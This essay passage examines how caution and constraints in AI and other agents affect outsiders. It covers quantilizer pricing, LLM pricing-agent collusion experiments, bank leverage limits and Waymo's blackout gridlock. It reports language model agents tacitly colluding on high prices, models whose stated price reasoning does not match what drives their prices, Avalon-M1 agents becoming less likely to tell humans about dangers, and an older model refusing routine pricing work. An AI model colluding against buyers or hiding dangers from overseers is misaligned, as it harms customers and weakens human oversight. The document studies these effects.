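In the two-shop pricing table, a shop earns more each day by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, so quantilizing makes both shops charge the low price more often. How much this helps customers depends on how often the managers charged that price. The table is for q = 0.1 and shops that choose independently.

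| Days each manager charges low | Days each quantilizer charges low | Both managers charge high | Both quantilizers charge high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 98% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 81% | 0% |

Customers do at least as well as they did under the managers. But programs that maximised each day's profit would charge the low price every day, so when managers rarely cut prices, the limit on optimisation keeps prices high. Pessimistic learning from a log of high prices has a similar effect.

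Carey's intuitive reason to trust the distribution is that designers may forget to list some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This is less convincing for harm to outsiders, because a sales manager who overcharges customers every day probably doesn't think of it as a mistake.

A comment under Carey's post raises a related problem with judging teachers by test scores. A school could quantilize by picking at random from the teachers above some score. But if the teachers choose how to teach, they might all teach to the test as much as they can, and the commenter knows of no game-theoretic argument that limits how misleading their scores would become. The same could happen with managers whose bonuses depend on profit, since the designer would be copying people who already exploit the measure.

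Taylor and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers. The distribution has to be safe to sample from at random, and random choices from its best 1% have to be good enough to do the job. For a shop, the designer could use records from a more competitive market, but would have to adjust them for differences in costs and demand. The designer would also have to decide which market was competitive enough, because the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't determine that.

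### Limiting the group instead

The fuel sellers could quantilize jointly. One program would rank complete sets of five prices by combined profit and pick from the best tenth, so no set would become more than ten times as likely as it is when the managers set the prices.

Alternatively, the agents could keep choosing separately and split the allowance. Five independent agents stay within a group limit of 0.1 if their values of q multiply to at least 0.1. If they split it equally, each uses a q of about 0.63, the fifth root of 0.1.

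The next table compares these methods, assuming that the very high price earns each seller $1,000 a day more than its ordinary price.

| Method | Days each seller charges the very high price | Days all five do | Extra profit per day, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted managers | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | $500 |
| Split allowance, q = 0.63 each | 16% | 1 in 10,000 | $792 |
| Joint choice, q = 0.1 | 38% | 1 in 10,000 | $1,905 |
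| Separate choices, q = 0.1 each | 100% | Every day | $5,000 |

Both remedies reduce the worst coincidence to about one day in 27 years. Splitting the allowance earns the sellers only $292 a day more than the managers earned, compared with $1,405 for the joint choice. But splitting is better for customers if they are harmed even when only some sellers charge the very high price. At least two sellers charge it on 18% of days with a split allowance and on 81% with a joint choice.

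Joint quantilizing suits agents with one owner, such as a fleet of warehouse robots. The owner could draw ten complete plans for the fleet from trusted records and use the best one. If the records include all the agents' actions together, this also preserves arrangements like the pharmacies' Sunday rota.

For competing sellers, a joint choice could create the harm it is meant to prevent. In the pricing table, the two shops' combined profit is highest when both charge the high price. If each manager charges the low price on 5% of days, a joint quantilizer with q at 0.1 makes both shops charge the high price every day. With separate quantilizers, both would charge it on only 25% of days. The guarantee still holds, because the managers both charged the high price on 90% of days. To avoid this, the program would have to count buyers' losses when it ranks the combinations of prices, and someone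 other than the sellers would probably have to run it.

A split allowance lets sellers keep setting their own prices, but someone still has to count the sellers and check their settings. If a sixth seller arrives and also uses 0.63, the limit on the increase in harm rises from ten times to about 16. If instead one of the original five switches to 0.1, the limit rises to about 63 times. That seller would earn roughly $840 a day more by switching, so a voluntary agreement may not last. A regulator or a company that supplied all five programs could enforce the split.

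The split also becomes very restrictive in large groups. With 50 sellers, each would need a q of about 0.955, so each could be at most about 5% more likely than its manager to take any given action, which is almost the same as copying the manager. If the harms only add up, this restriction is unnecessary, because separate quantilizers with a q of 0.1 already keep total harm within ten times the trusted level.

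Another option is to stop asking each agent for the highest score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims to keep several expected totals within an acceptable range. For example, it might have to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. A fuel seller could have one target range for its profit and another for its average price, and would have no reason to charge more once it met both. But limits on each seller's averages don't prevent sellers from charging high prices on the same days. If all five charged the very high price on the same 10% of days, perhaps the coldest ones, each could meet its targets while poorer households went cold on those days.

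## Do language model agents keep prices high out of caution?

A shop can also let a language model set its prices. The model follows written instructions and needs no training on the shop's own market, so any caution it shows must come from its earlier training or the wording of its instructions. These agents write out plans before choosing a price, and some plans include warnings against price wars. The warnings may not show that caution keeps prices high, because a plan can mention a price war without affecting the price.

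### A cautious prompt and a bold one

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. With prices scaled to match, the competitive price is again about $1.47 and the cartel price about $1.92. Each session lasted 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and notes it had written in the previous round. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices.

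The researchers compared two prompts, each in 21 sessions. In both, they told the agent to explore and to maximise long-run profit. In the cautious prompt, they added "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the bold prompt, they allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and pointed out that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor.

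Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the bold prompt charged $1.69 on average and had a profit index of about 0.55. Agents with the cautious prompt charged substantially more, sometimes more than a cartel would, and their combined profits were close to a cartel's. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, the cautious one charged more and the bold one earned more, much like the two growers when only one worried about risk. In February 2026, the researchers gave the cautious prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.2, which charged $1.79 on average and had a profit index of about 0.43.

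This comes close to a test of designed caution, but the prompts differ in more than their attitude to risk, since only the bold one includes a reminder that lower prices increase sales. This wasn't new to agents with either prompt, who agreed with it in all 20 trials when asked, but the reminder may have drawn attention to undercutting.

A further experiment with auctions suggests that such reminders matter a great deal. Two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and both prompts allowed risky or aggressive options. One prompt added that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Bidders reminded about lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, at the seller's expense, while those reminded about winning made 0.6%. Both prompts used the same wording about risk, so it can't explain the difference.

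### Planting a warning about price wars

Fish and colleagues then searched the pricing agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences contained one, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the cautious prompt. But this is only a correlation, because the prompt could have changed the plans and the prices separately.

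There is also good reason not to take a model's written reasoning at face value. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the influences on price that nine models described with those that actually predicted their prices. Models that gave more accurate explanations did not reliably earn lower profits. GPT-5 gave the most accurate explanations and still earned profits well above the competitive level. Mistral 7B also earned profits above that level, though it never wrote about cooperating.

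To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues changed the plans. They reset a finished session to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose its price again with the same market history. They did this 3,024 times, using three such sentences, and compared each new price with the original. They then repeated the test with sentences about undercutting the competitor. The table shows the average change in price.

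| Planted plan | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +2.0 cents | +5.8 cents | +3.9 cents |
| Undercut the competitor | −5.0 cents | −2.5 cents | −3.8 cents |

This is much closer to causal evidence than reading the plans, because the researchers changed the text and kept the market history fixed. They also erased the agent's notes in both tests, which could have affected the price. But prices moved in opposite directions, so the planted sentences must have made a difference. The gap between the two tests, nearly 8 cents, is probably the best measure of how much the content of a plan matters.

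The experiment doesn't show that concern about price wars explains most of the high prices. Agents with the bold prompt charged about 22 cents more than the competitive price, and planting a warning raised their price by only 6 cents. The test covered rounds 2 to 13 and measured one price after each change, so the effect could grow or fade over a whole session. An agent might also follow a planted plan because models are trained to follow instructions, even if it would rarely write such a plan itself. Fish and colleagues suggest that the cautious prompt already makes agents avoid price wars without mentioning them, which would explain why the planted warning had less effect on those agents.

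Agents that talk more about price wars don't always set higher prices. In another version of the bold prompt, the researchers told agents that profit now is better than profit later. Their plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, but the average price stayed at $1.69. The new wording may have made the agents write more about the future while giving them less reason to protect future profits.

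### Would the rival have started a price war?

If a rival would really have answered a price cut with a price war, the high prices were enforced collusion. Otherwise, they were closer to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which agents avoid cutting prices because they fear a price war, and so never learn that the fear is mistaken.

Fish and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They found that when a competitor's price was $1 lower in one round, an agent with the cautious prompt charged about 10 cents less in the next, compared with about 2 cents less for an agent with the bold prompt. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is stronger under the cautious prompt.

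But these reactions are weaker than the 29 to 44 cents that Tran and Yu calculated for a seller with no interest in future profits. The cautious agents' prices also changed slowly, so their reaction to a lasting cut would build over several rounds, but only to about 20 cents. These estimates come from ordinary price changes, and a large, deliberate cut might have provoked a stronger response. In Tran and Yu's audit, most prompted models never punished such cuts. The agents may therefore have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have started.

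### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same market to test pairs of agents that differed from each other. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how much weight to give future profits, and in some pairs they hid the rival's past prices from one agent. The table shows average prices for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5-mini.

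| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| One can't see the other's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | $1.05 |

Differences between the sellers lowered both models' prices, but GPT-5-mini still charged more than the cartel price of $1.92. As with the most cautious growers, the profit index understates the harm to buyers. The index is about 0.96 when both sellers charge $2.00 but only about 0.14 when both charge $2.31, because they lose so many customers at the higher price.

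A patient DeepSeek agent's prices were closer to the competitive level when its rival used a different kind of algorithm than when its rival was a smaller model of the same kind. Against a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. They stayed 21% above it when the agent faced a smaller version of itself, with 14 billion parameters.

Keppo and colleagues also found that high prices became harder to sustain with more sellers. With five sellers, they report prices only 3% above the competitive level. But they use the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The next table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

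| DeepSeek sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The figure for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so it may understate what most customers paid. High prices therefore seem less fragile than the paper suggests, though prices with five sellers had still not settled into a stable agreement after 1,000 rounds. The five sellers kept writing about avoiding price wars.

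A later experiment, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), casts more doubt on the idea that variety protects buyers. It tested the cheapest models from four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and DeepSeek Flash 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none of it because its prices drifted above the cartel level, so buyers paid more without any gain to the sellers.

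Mixing the models did not lower profits by itself. Markets that included Gemini were more cartel-like than expected from the single-model results, because Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them high. Markets that included Claude were less cartel-like than expected, because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one seller of each model had a significantly lower profit index than the average single-model market.

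Gemini did little to defend its high price. Once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. The Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and earned more. In this market, a seller that keeps its price high mainly helps its rivals, so its owner would have a reason to switch to another model.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

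The agents in the second group were cautious in their own way. They changed their probabilities slowly, favoured prices that had recently been profitable, and rarely tried prices much higher than their current ones. This helped buyers because the agents were unfamiliar with high prices, as were the pessimistic shops that learned from a price war.

### Telling agents not to collude

When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. At that price, 4 cents above cost, each seller would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit. Few firms would choose to give their agents this instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check that they had.

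Written instructions have worked less well in other tests. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which sellers chose quantities rather than prices. A written ban did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. GPT-5-mini was one of the three models tested, so the instruction that worked well on prices may not work in other markets.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a written warning with two stronger measures. The agents used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. The table shows average prices from seven sessions for each combination.

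| Measure | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | $1.45 |
| Deduction from profit for overcharging | $1.51 | $1.43 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 |

The competitive price is $1.47 in the first three rows and about $1.38 in the last, where the extra seller changes the market. The warning cut the cautious agents' overcharge by more than half. It also slightly raised the price charged by agents with the bold prompt, though this could easily be chance with so few sessions.

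The deduction is an outcome penalty based on buyers' losses. It is calculated by multiplying a running total of how far a seller's prices have exceeded the competitive level by a chance of detection that rises with the market price. The result is subtracted from the seller's profit, and the agents saw only the lower profit, not the formula. All seven sessions with the cautious prompt ended above the competitive price without the deduction, compared with three when it was applied. This suggests that a penalty can make cautious agents safer for outsiders if it covers outsiders' losses, but the regulator in the simulation knew the competitive price exactly.

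Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, even though that seller picked random prices around $1.47 and didn't try to undercut anyone. Part of the drop is ordinary competition, since customers had another place to buy. Adding a seller is also the hardest measure to copy, because a regulator can't easily add a real competitor to every market.

### Does safety training matter?

Developers usually train language models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training might make a pricing agent less willing to overcharge, or more cooperative with its rivals and so less willing to undercut them.

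Refusal training seems to cover explicit requests better than the effects of ordinary pricing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not, but GPT-4 agents had already charged well above the competitive price in their experiments. An older model, Claude 2.1, refused to go on setting prices in two of three trial sessions, even though it was the only seller. In one refusal, it said that its advice might take advantage of consumers. A firm that met such a refusal could switch to another model.

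Lee and Park's results allow a rough comparison between models. The table shows each model's profit index when it competed against copies of itself.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested |
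| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The three commercial models earned the most, and Lee and Park suggest that their safety training could be one reason. But these models are also more capable than the small open ones, some of which priced very badly. Llama-3.1 8B scored below about −1.9, the score for two sellers that make no profit, so it was selling at a loss. A model competent enough to avoid such losses would score higher whatever its safety training.

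A more direct approach is to change one model's values and see how its prices change. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on simple economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The rational version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the moral version learned to balance its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. They then had each version set prices in a market with two sellers.

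| Version of GPT-4o | Prompt that encourages high prices | Prompt that encourages competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Close to the cartel price | Slightly above competitive |
| Rational | Moderately above competitive | Competitive |
| Moral | Above competitive, but lowest of the three | Well below competitive |

Both kinds of training lowered prices compared with the ordinary model, which had already been through OpenAI's usual safety training. Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary model cooperated too much in the simple games and responded only weakly to incentives. These findings fit the idea that general helpfulness training makes a model reluctant to compete, but they don't establish it, because the ordinary model differs from its earlier versions in many other ways.

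The moral version's low prices are surprising, because its rule could justify a cartel. In the pricing table from the start, undercutting earns a shop 6 if its rival keeps the high price and 4.5 if its rival undercuts too. Suppose the shop gives weight κ to what it would earn if its rival made the same choice:

moral value of undercutting = (1 − κ) × 6 + κ × 4.5

Matching the high price is worth 5 either way, so the shop keeps its price high once κ is above two-thirds. Under its moral rule, the shop considers what would happen if every seller did the same, and every seller is better off when prices are high. The trained model did the opposite, which suggests it learned something broader than the rule, perhaps a general sense of fairness that includes customers. Neither version was trained to be cautious, so the experiment shows that values affect prices but not what caution would do.

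None of these experiments isolates the effect of safety training. Researchers could do so by taking two copies of a model that already follows instructions, giving one of them safety training, and having both set prices with the same prompt and history. Safety training combines several things that may push prices in different directions, so researchers could also train some copies only to refuse harmful requests and others only to avoid risky actions.

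### Agents that share a reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a whole organisation and measured how it treated people outside its group as training progressed. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies share files and a message board, and training rewards every copy equally for what the organisation achieves.

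The researchers tested the model throughout training in three scenarios where people needed to know about a danger. No agent took control away from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at every stage at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell a human what was happening. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered.

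Avalon-M1 had no penalty for risk, uncertainty or bad outcomes, so these results are more about loyalty to a group than about conservative training. They still show that an agent can refuse to cause harm and leave outsiders unprotected. A pricing agent might likewise refuse to join a cartel but not warn anyone that its rivals had formed one. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. They plan to train agents with a reward for reporting problems to people outside the organisation.

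## What happens when many cautious agents take the same safe action at once?

In most of the earlier examples, outsiders lost because cautious agents competed less. Caution can also harm outsiders when the agents aren't rivals and gain nothing from the harm. Selling a risky asset or stopping a car may be the safest thing one agent can do, but many agents doing it at once can overload something everyone shares, such as a market or a road.

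### A limit that forces funds to sell

Suppose an investment fund uses 10 of its own capital and 90 of borrowed money to buy assets worth 100. Its bank lets it hold assets worth at most ten times its capital. If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99 and the capital falls to 9. The fund may now hold only 90 in assets, so it has to sell 9 and repay part of its loan.

The limit protects the bank, and one small fund's sale hardly affects anyone else. But if other funds have the same assets, debts and limit, each fund's sale lowers the price for the rest, which reduces their capital and forces them to sell again. The table shows the end result if every 9 of sales lowers the price by 0.1%.

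| Identical funds | Total fall in price | Capital left in each fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.9 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.9 |

The funds would all be better off if none of them sold, so this harm doesn't suit them in the way that high prices suit a pair of shops. Outsiders lose too. A pensioner who has to sell the same assets that week gets less for them, and banks that run short of capital may lend less to households and firms. (People who buy while prices are low gain.)

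### Risk limits that create risk

Many banks limit their risk using Value at Risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. They try to keep enough capital to cover it. For example, a bank with capital of 10 can hold assets of 100 if its VaR is 10% of their value. If prices start to swing twice as much, the VaR rises to 20% and the bank can hold only 50, even if it hasn't lost anything.

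*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market where financial institutions care only about profit but must keep their value at risk (VaR) within their capital. This limit makes them act as if they were risk-averse, and more so as their capital shrinks. Unlike the over-pruning traders, who held back because of bad luck in learning, these institutions correctly predict how much prices will swing, so better learning wouldn't solve the problem.

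The limit can calm the market or disturb it, depending on how much capital the institutions have. In the model's example, price volatility would be 40% a year without them. Institutions with plenty of capital buy when prices fall, which brings volatility below 40%, but those with little capital have to sell, which can push it far above 40%. They sell all their risky assets at once, so even the prices of unrelated assets fall together.

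Danielsson and colleagues compare this to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge. When the bridge swayed slightly, pedestrians all shifted the same way to keep their balance, which made it sway more. A related VoxEU column, *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, concludes that "individually optimal risk management makes systemic financial crises sharper, larger, and more costly". Simulations support a weaker claim, because some form of risk limit helped in many of them.

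### When a tighter limit causes more failures

In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos simulated ten funds that buy an asset when its price is below its true value. The funds can borrow to buy more, up to a maximum ratio of assets to capital, called leverage. Other traders place nearly random orders. When the price falls, a fund below its maximum leverage buys more, which steadies the market, but a fund at its maximum has to sell. The largest price falls all happened when at least one fund was at its maximum, and ordinary random orders were enough to start a crash.

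The researchers then compared a fixed maximum with one that tightened whenever prices had recently swung more:

leverage limit = fixed maximum / (1 + 100 × recent variance of the price)

The limit never fell below 1, so funds could always invest their own money. It was also never looser than the fixed limit, yet more funds failed under it when the fixed limit was between 7 and 15. Lowering the limit for every fund at once caused heavy selling at the worst time.

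*Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013) extended the simulation to test two stricter policies. One imitated Basel II, a set of international banking rules, by lowering the leverage limit in proportion as volatility rose above a benchmark. With a maximum of 15, for example, funds could hold only 7.5 times their capital when volatility was twice the benchmark. The other required funds to buy options that would cover any loss on their loans.

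The researchers ran each policy 100 times at maximum leverages from 1 to 20 and measured how often the most aggressive fund failed. Both policies reduced failures when the maximum was low but increased them when it was above about 11. Banks still lost less under both policies at every maximum. The model assumes that a government or bailout fund covers the banks' losses, so taxpayers could be better off under a policy that made more funds fail, though prices were generally more volatile.

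### How much caution, and when

A bank can be cautious by always borrowing little, or by borrowing less whenever the market looks dangerous. Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, studied the difference with a simulated bank that estimates risk from past prices and sets its leverage as follows:

target leverage = α / estimated volatility

Here α measures how much risk the bank accepts. If α is 0.1 and volatility is 2%, the bank aims for a leverage of 5. If volatility falls to 1%, it aims for 10. Its borrowing gradually pushes prices up until a small disturbance raises its estimate of risk. It then sells into a falling market. The bank's estimate of risk is lowest just before a crash, when the actual risk is highest.

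Several rules reduced these cycles:

- A low α, or a low fixed cap on leverage, kept the market fairly stable.
- Letting leverage rise with volatility, the reverse of the usual practice, allowed the bank to take more risk before the market became unstable.
- Easing the limit after prices fell and tightening it after they rose cut the variation in prices by about a factor of ten. But if the regulator reacted too strongly, most of this benefit disappeared.

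Aymanns and Farmer say their results are not a case for abandoning risk management. A bank that never adjusted its borrowing would eventually take on so much risk that it failed. Farmer writes in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) that the Basel II approach is best when outside shocks are large, the bank is small and leverage is low, but that keeping leverage nearly constant is better when the bank is large or leverage is high.

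For AI agents, this suggests that steady caution may be safer for a group than caution that increases suddenly when conditions look unfamiliar. But the simulated funds and banks follow fixed rules and don't learn. The simulations also assume much of the similarity that causes the trouble. Aymanns and Farmer represent many identical banks with a single one, and Thurner and colleagues' funds all use the same estimate of the asset's value.

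### What central banks say about AI traders

The Bank of England has warned several times that AI traders might behave alike. In April 2025, its *Financial Stability in Focus* described a future in which firms with advanced AI strategies hold similar positions and react alike to stress, which would amplify shocks. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. One project, run with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

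The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, committee member Jonathan Hall named collusion as another danger, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). AI traders might therefore harm outsiders by competing less in calm markets and by selling together in a crisis.

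So far, these are only forecasts. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) states that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, though the risk could grow quickly. In a survey that Business Quarter describes, 46% of financial firms had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The warnings also aren't specific to cautious agents, since agents that rely on the same data or the same model could all buy too eagerly as well as all sell.

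### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

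Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually get two. If a blackout raises requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Each car is still doing what would be safest if it were the only one asking.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule early on "out of an abundance of caution", and that it worked well in smaller outages. Its solution is to give the cars more information about outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders.

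This incident is stronger evidence about designed caution than most of the market simulations, because a company chose the rule for safety and some of the harm fell on people outside the company. But it is only one case, and Waymo says the main causes of the gridlock were the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of stopped cars or the length of the delays. The rule was also a procedure for getting help, and Waymo doesn't say whether training made the cars more likely to use it.

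In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some cars blocked each other. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that the power cut may have disrupted wireless communications, or that Waymo may have handled the queue of requests badly. If so, the cars' caution would be only part of the explanation.

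Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could have the same problem. It asks its mentor for help less and less over time, but if a thousand copies share a mentor, an event that is new to one copy may be new to all of them. They would then all ask for help at once, when the mentor was busiest.

### Too much caution or too little?

One bad evening of traffic has to be weighed against Waymo's overall safety record. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This benefits pedestrians and people in other cars as well as passengers. The result also fits the simulated driving experiment in which risk-averse cars crashed much less often.

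Such a large reduction in injuries could easily outweigh occasional traffic jams. But the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from caution, let alone from the rule about dark signals. A comparison of crash rates also leaves out other kinds of harm, such as any harm the delay causes a patient when a stopped taxi holds up an ambulance.

Waymo has also had trouble because its cars weren't cautious enough. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, according to the same Fortune article. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

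These accounts don't connect the freeway incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but they do show why making cars more decisive everywhere would be a poor remedy. Hesitation may hold up traffic at a dark junction, but it may also keep a car from hitting a construction worker on a closed road.

### Staggered and varied responses

The funds would do much better if they borrowed different amounts. Suppose five of the funds in the ten-fund example held assets of 50 instead of 100, with the same capital of 10. They wouldn't reach their limit until prices had fallen by about 11%. Only the other five would have to sell, so the price would fall by 1.9% instead of 5%, and the funds with less debt could buy some of what the others sold.

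Varied opinions may also help. In Poledna and colleagues' simulation, funds acted less in unison when each had its own view of the asset's value. But competition can reduce such differences. When Thurner and colleagues gave nine funds a maximum leverage of 3 and let the tenth borrow more, the tenth earned higher returns and attracted more money. A fund that keeps its borrowing low for the good of the market may therefore lose its investors before the next crash.

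Staggering the sales would give other buyers time to appear. Farmer finds that systemic risk falls dramatically when banks move more slowly towards their target leverage. But a bank that waits stays above its limit for longer and would lose more if prices kept falling. Each fund also has a reason to sell before the others, while the price is still high. Funds are therefore unlikely to take turns unless a lender or regulator makes them.

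A regulator could also let banks use some of their reserves in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues recommend building up extra capital in good times and drawing it down in bad ones. They repeat a story by the economist Charles Goodhart to show that a reserve is no help if banks may never use it. A traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi, but the driver refuses the fare because a local rule says that a taxi must be at the stand at all times.

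In the hypothetical blackout, staff receive 900 requests in an hour and can answer only 600, so staggering the requests wouldn't have solved the problem alone. Making cars wait a random time before asking would shorten the queue but leave the cars standing in the road. The company needs to reduce the number of requests, for example by letting one person's answer about an outage apply to many junctions. Waymo's update may also reduce requests, but if it gives every car the same wrong information, they could all make the same mistake.

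Varying how careful the cars are would also be risky, since the least careful ones might hurt someone. It would be safer to vary where the cars go when they are unsure. Some could turn into side streets and others could avoid the area, so that they don't all stop at the same junctions.

Waymo did stagger part of its response. After pausing the service, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to keep the roads clear for emergency vehicles. A company can do this with its own fleet but can't direct another company's cars. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road.
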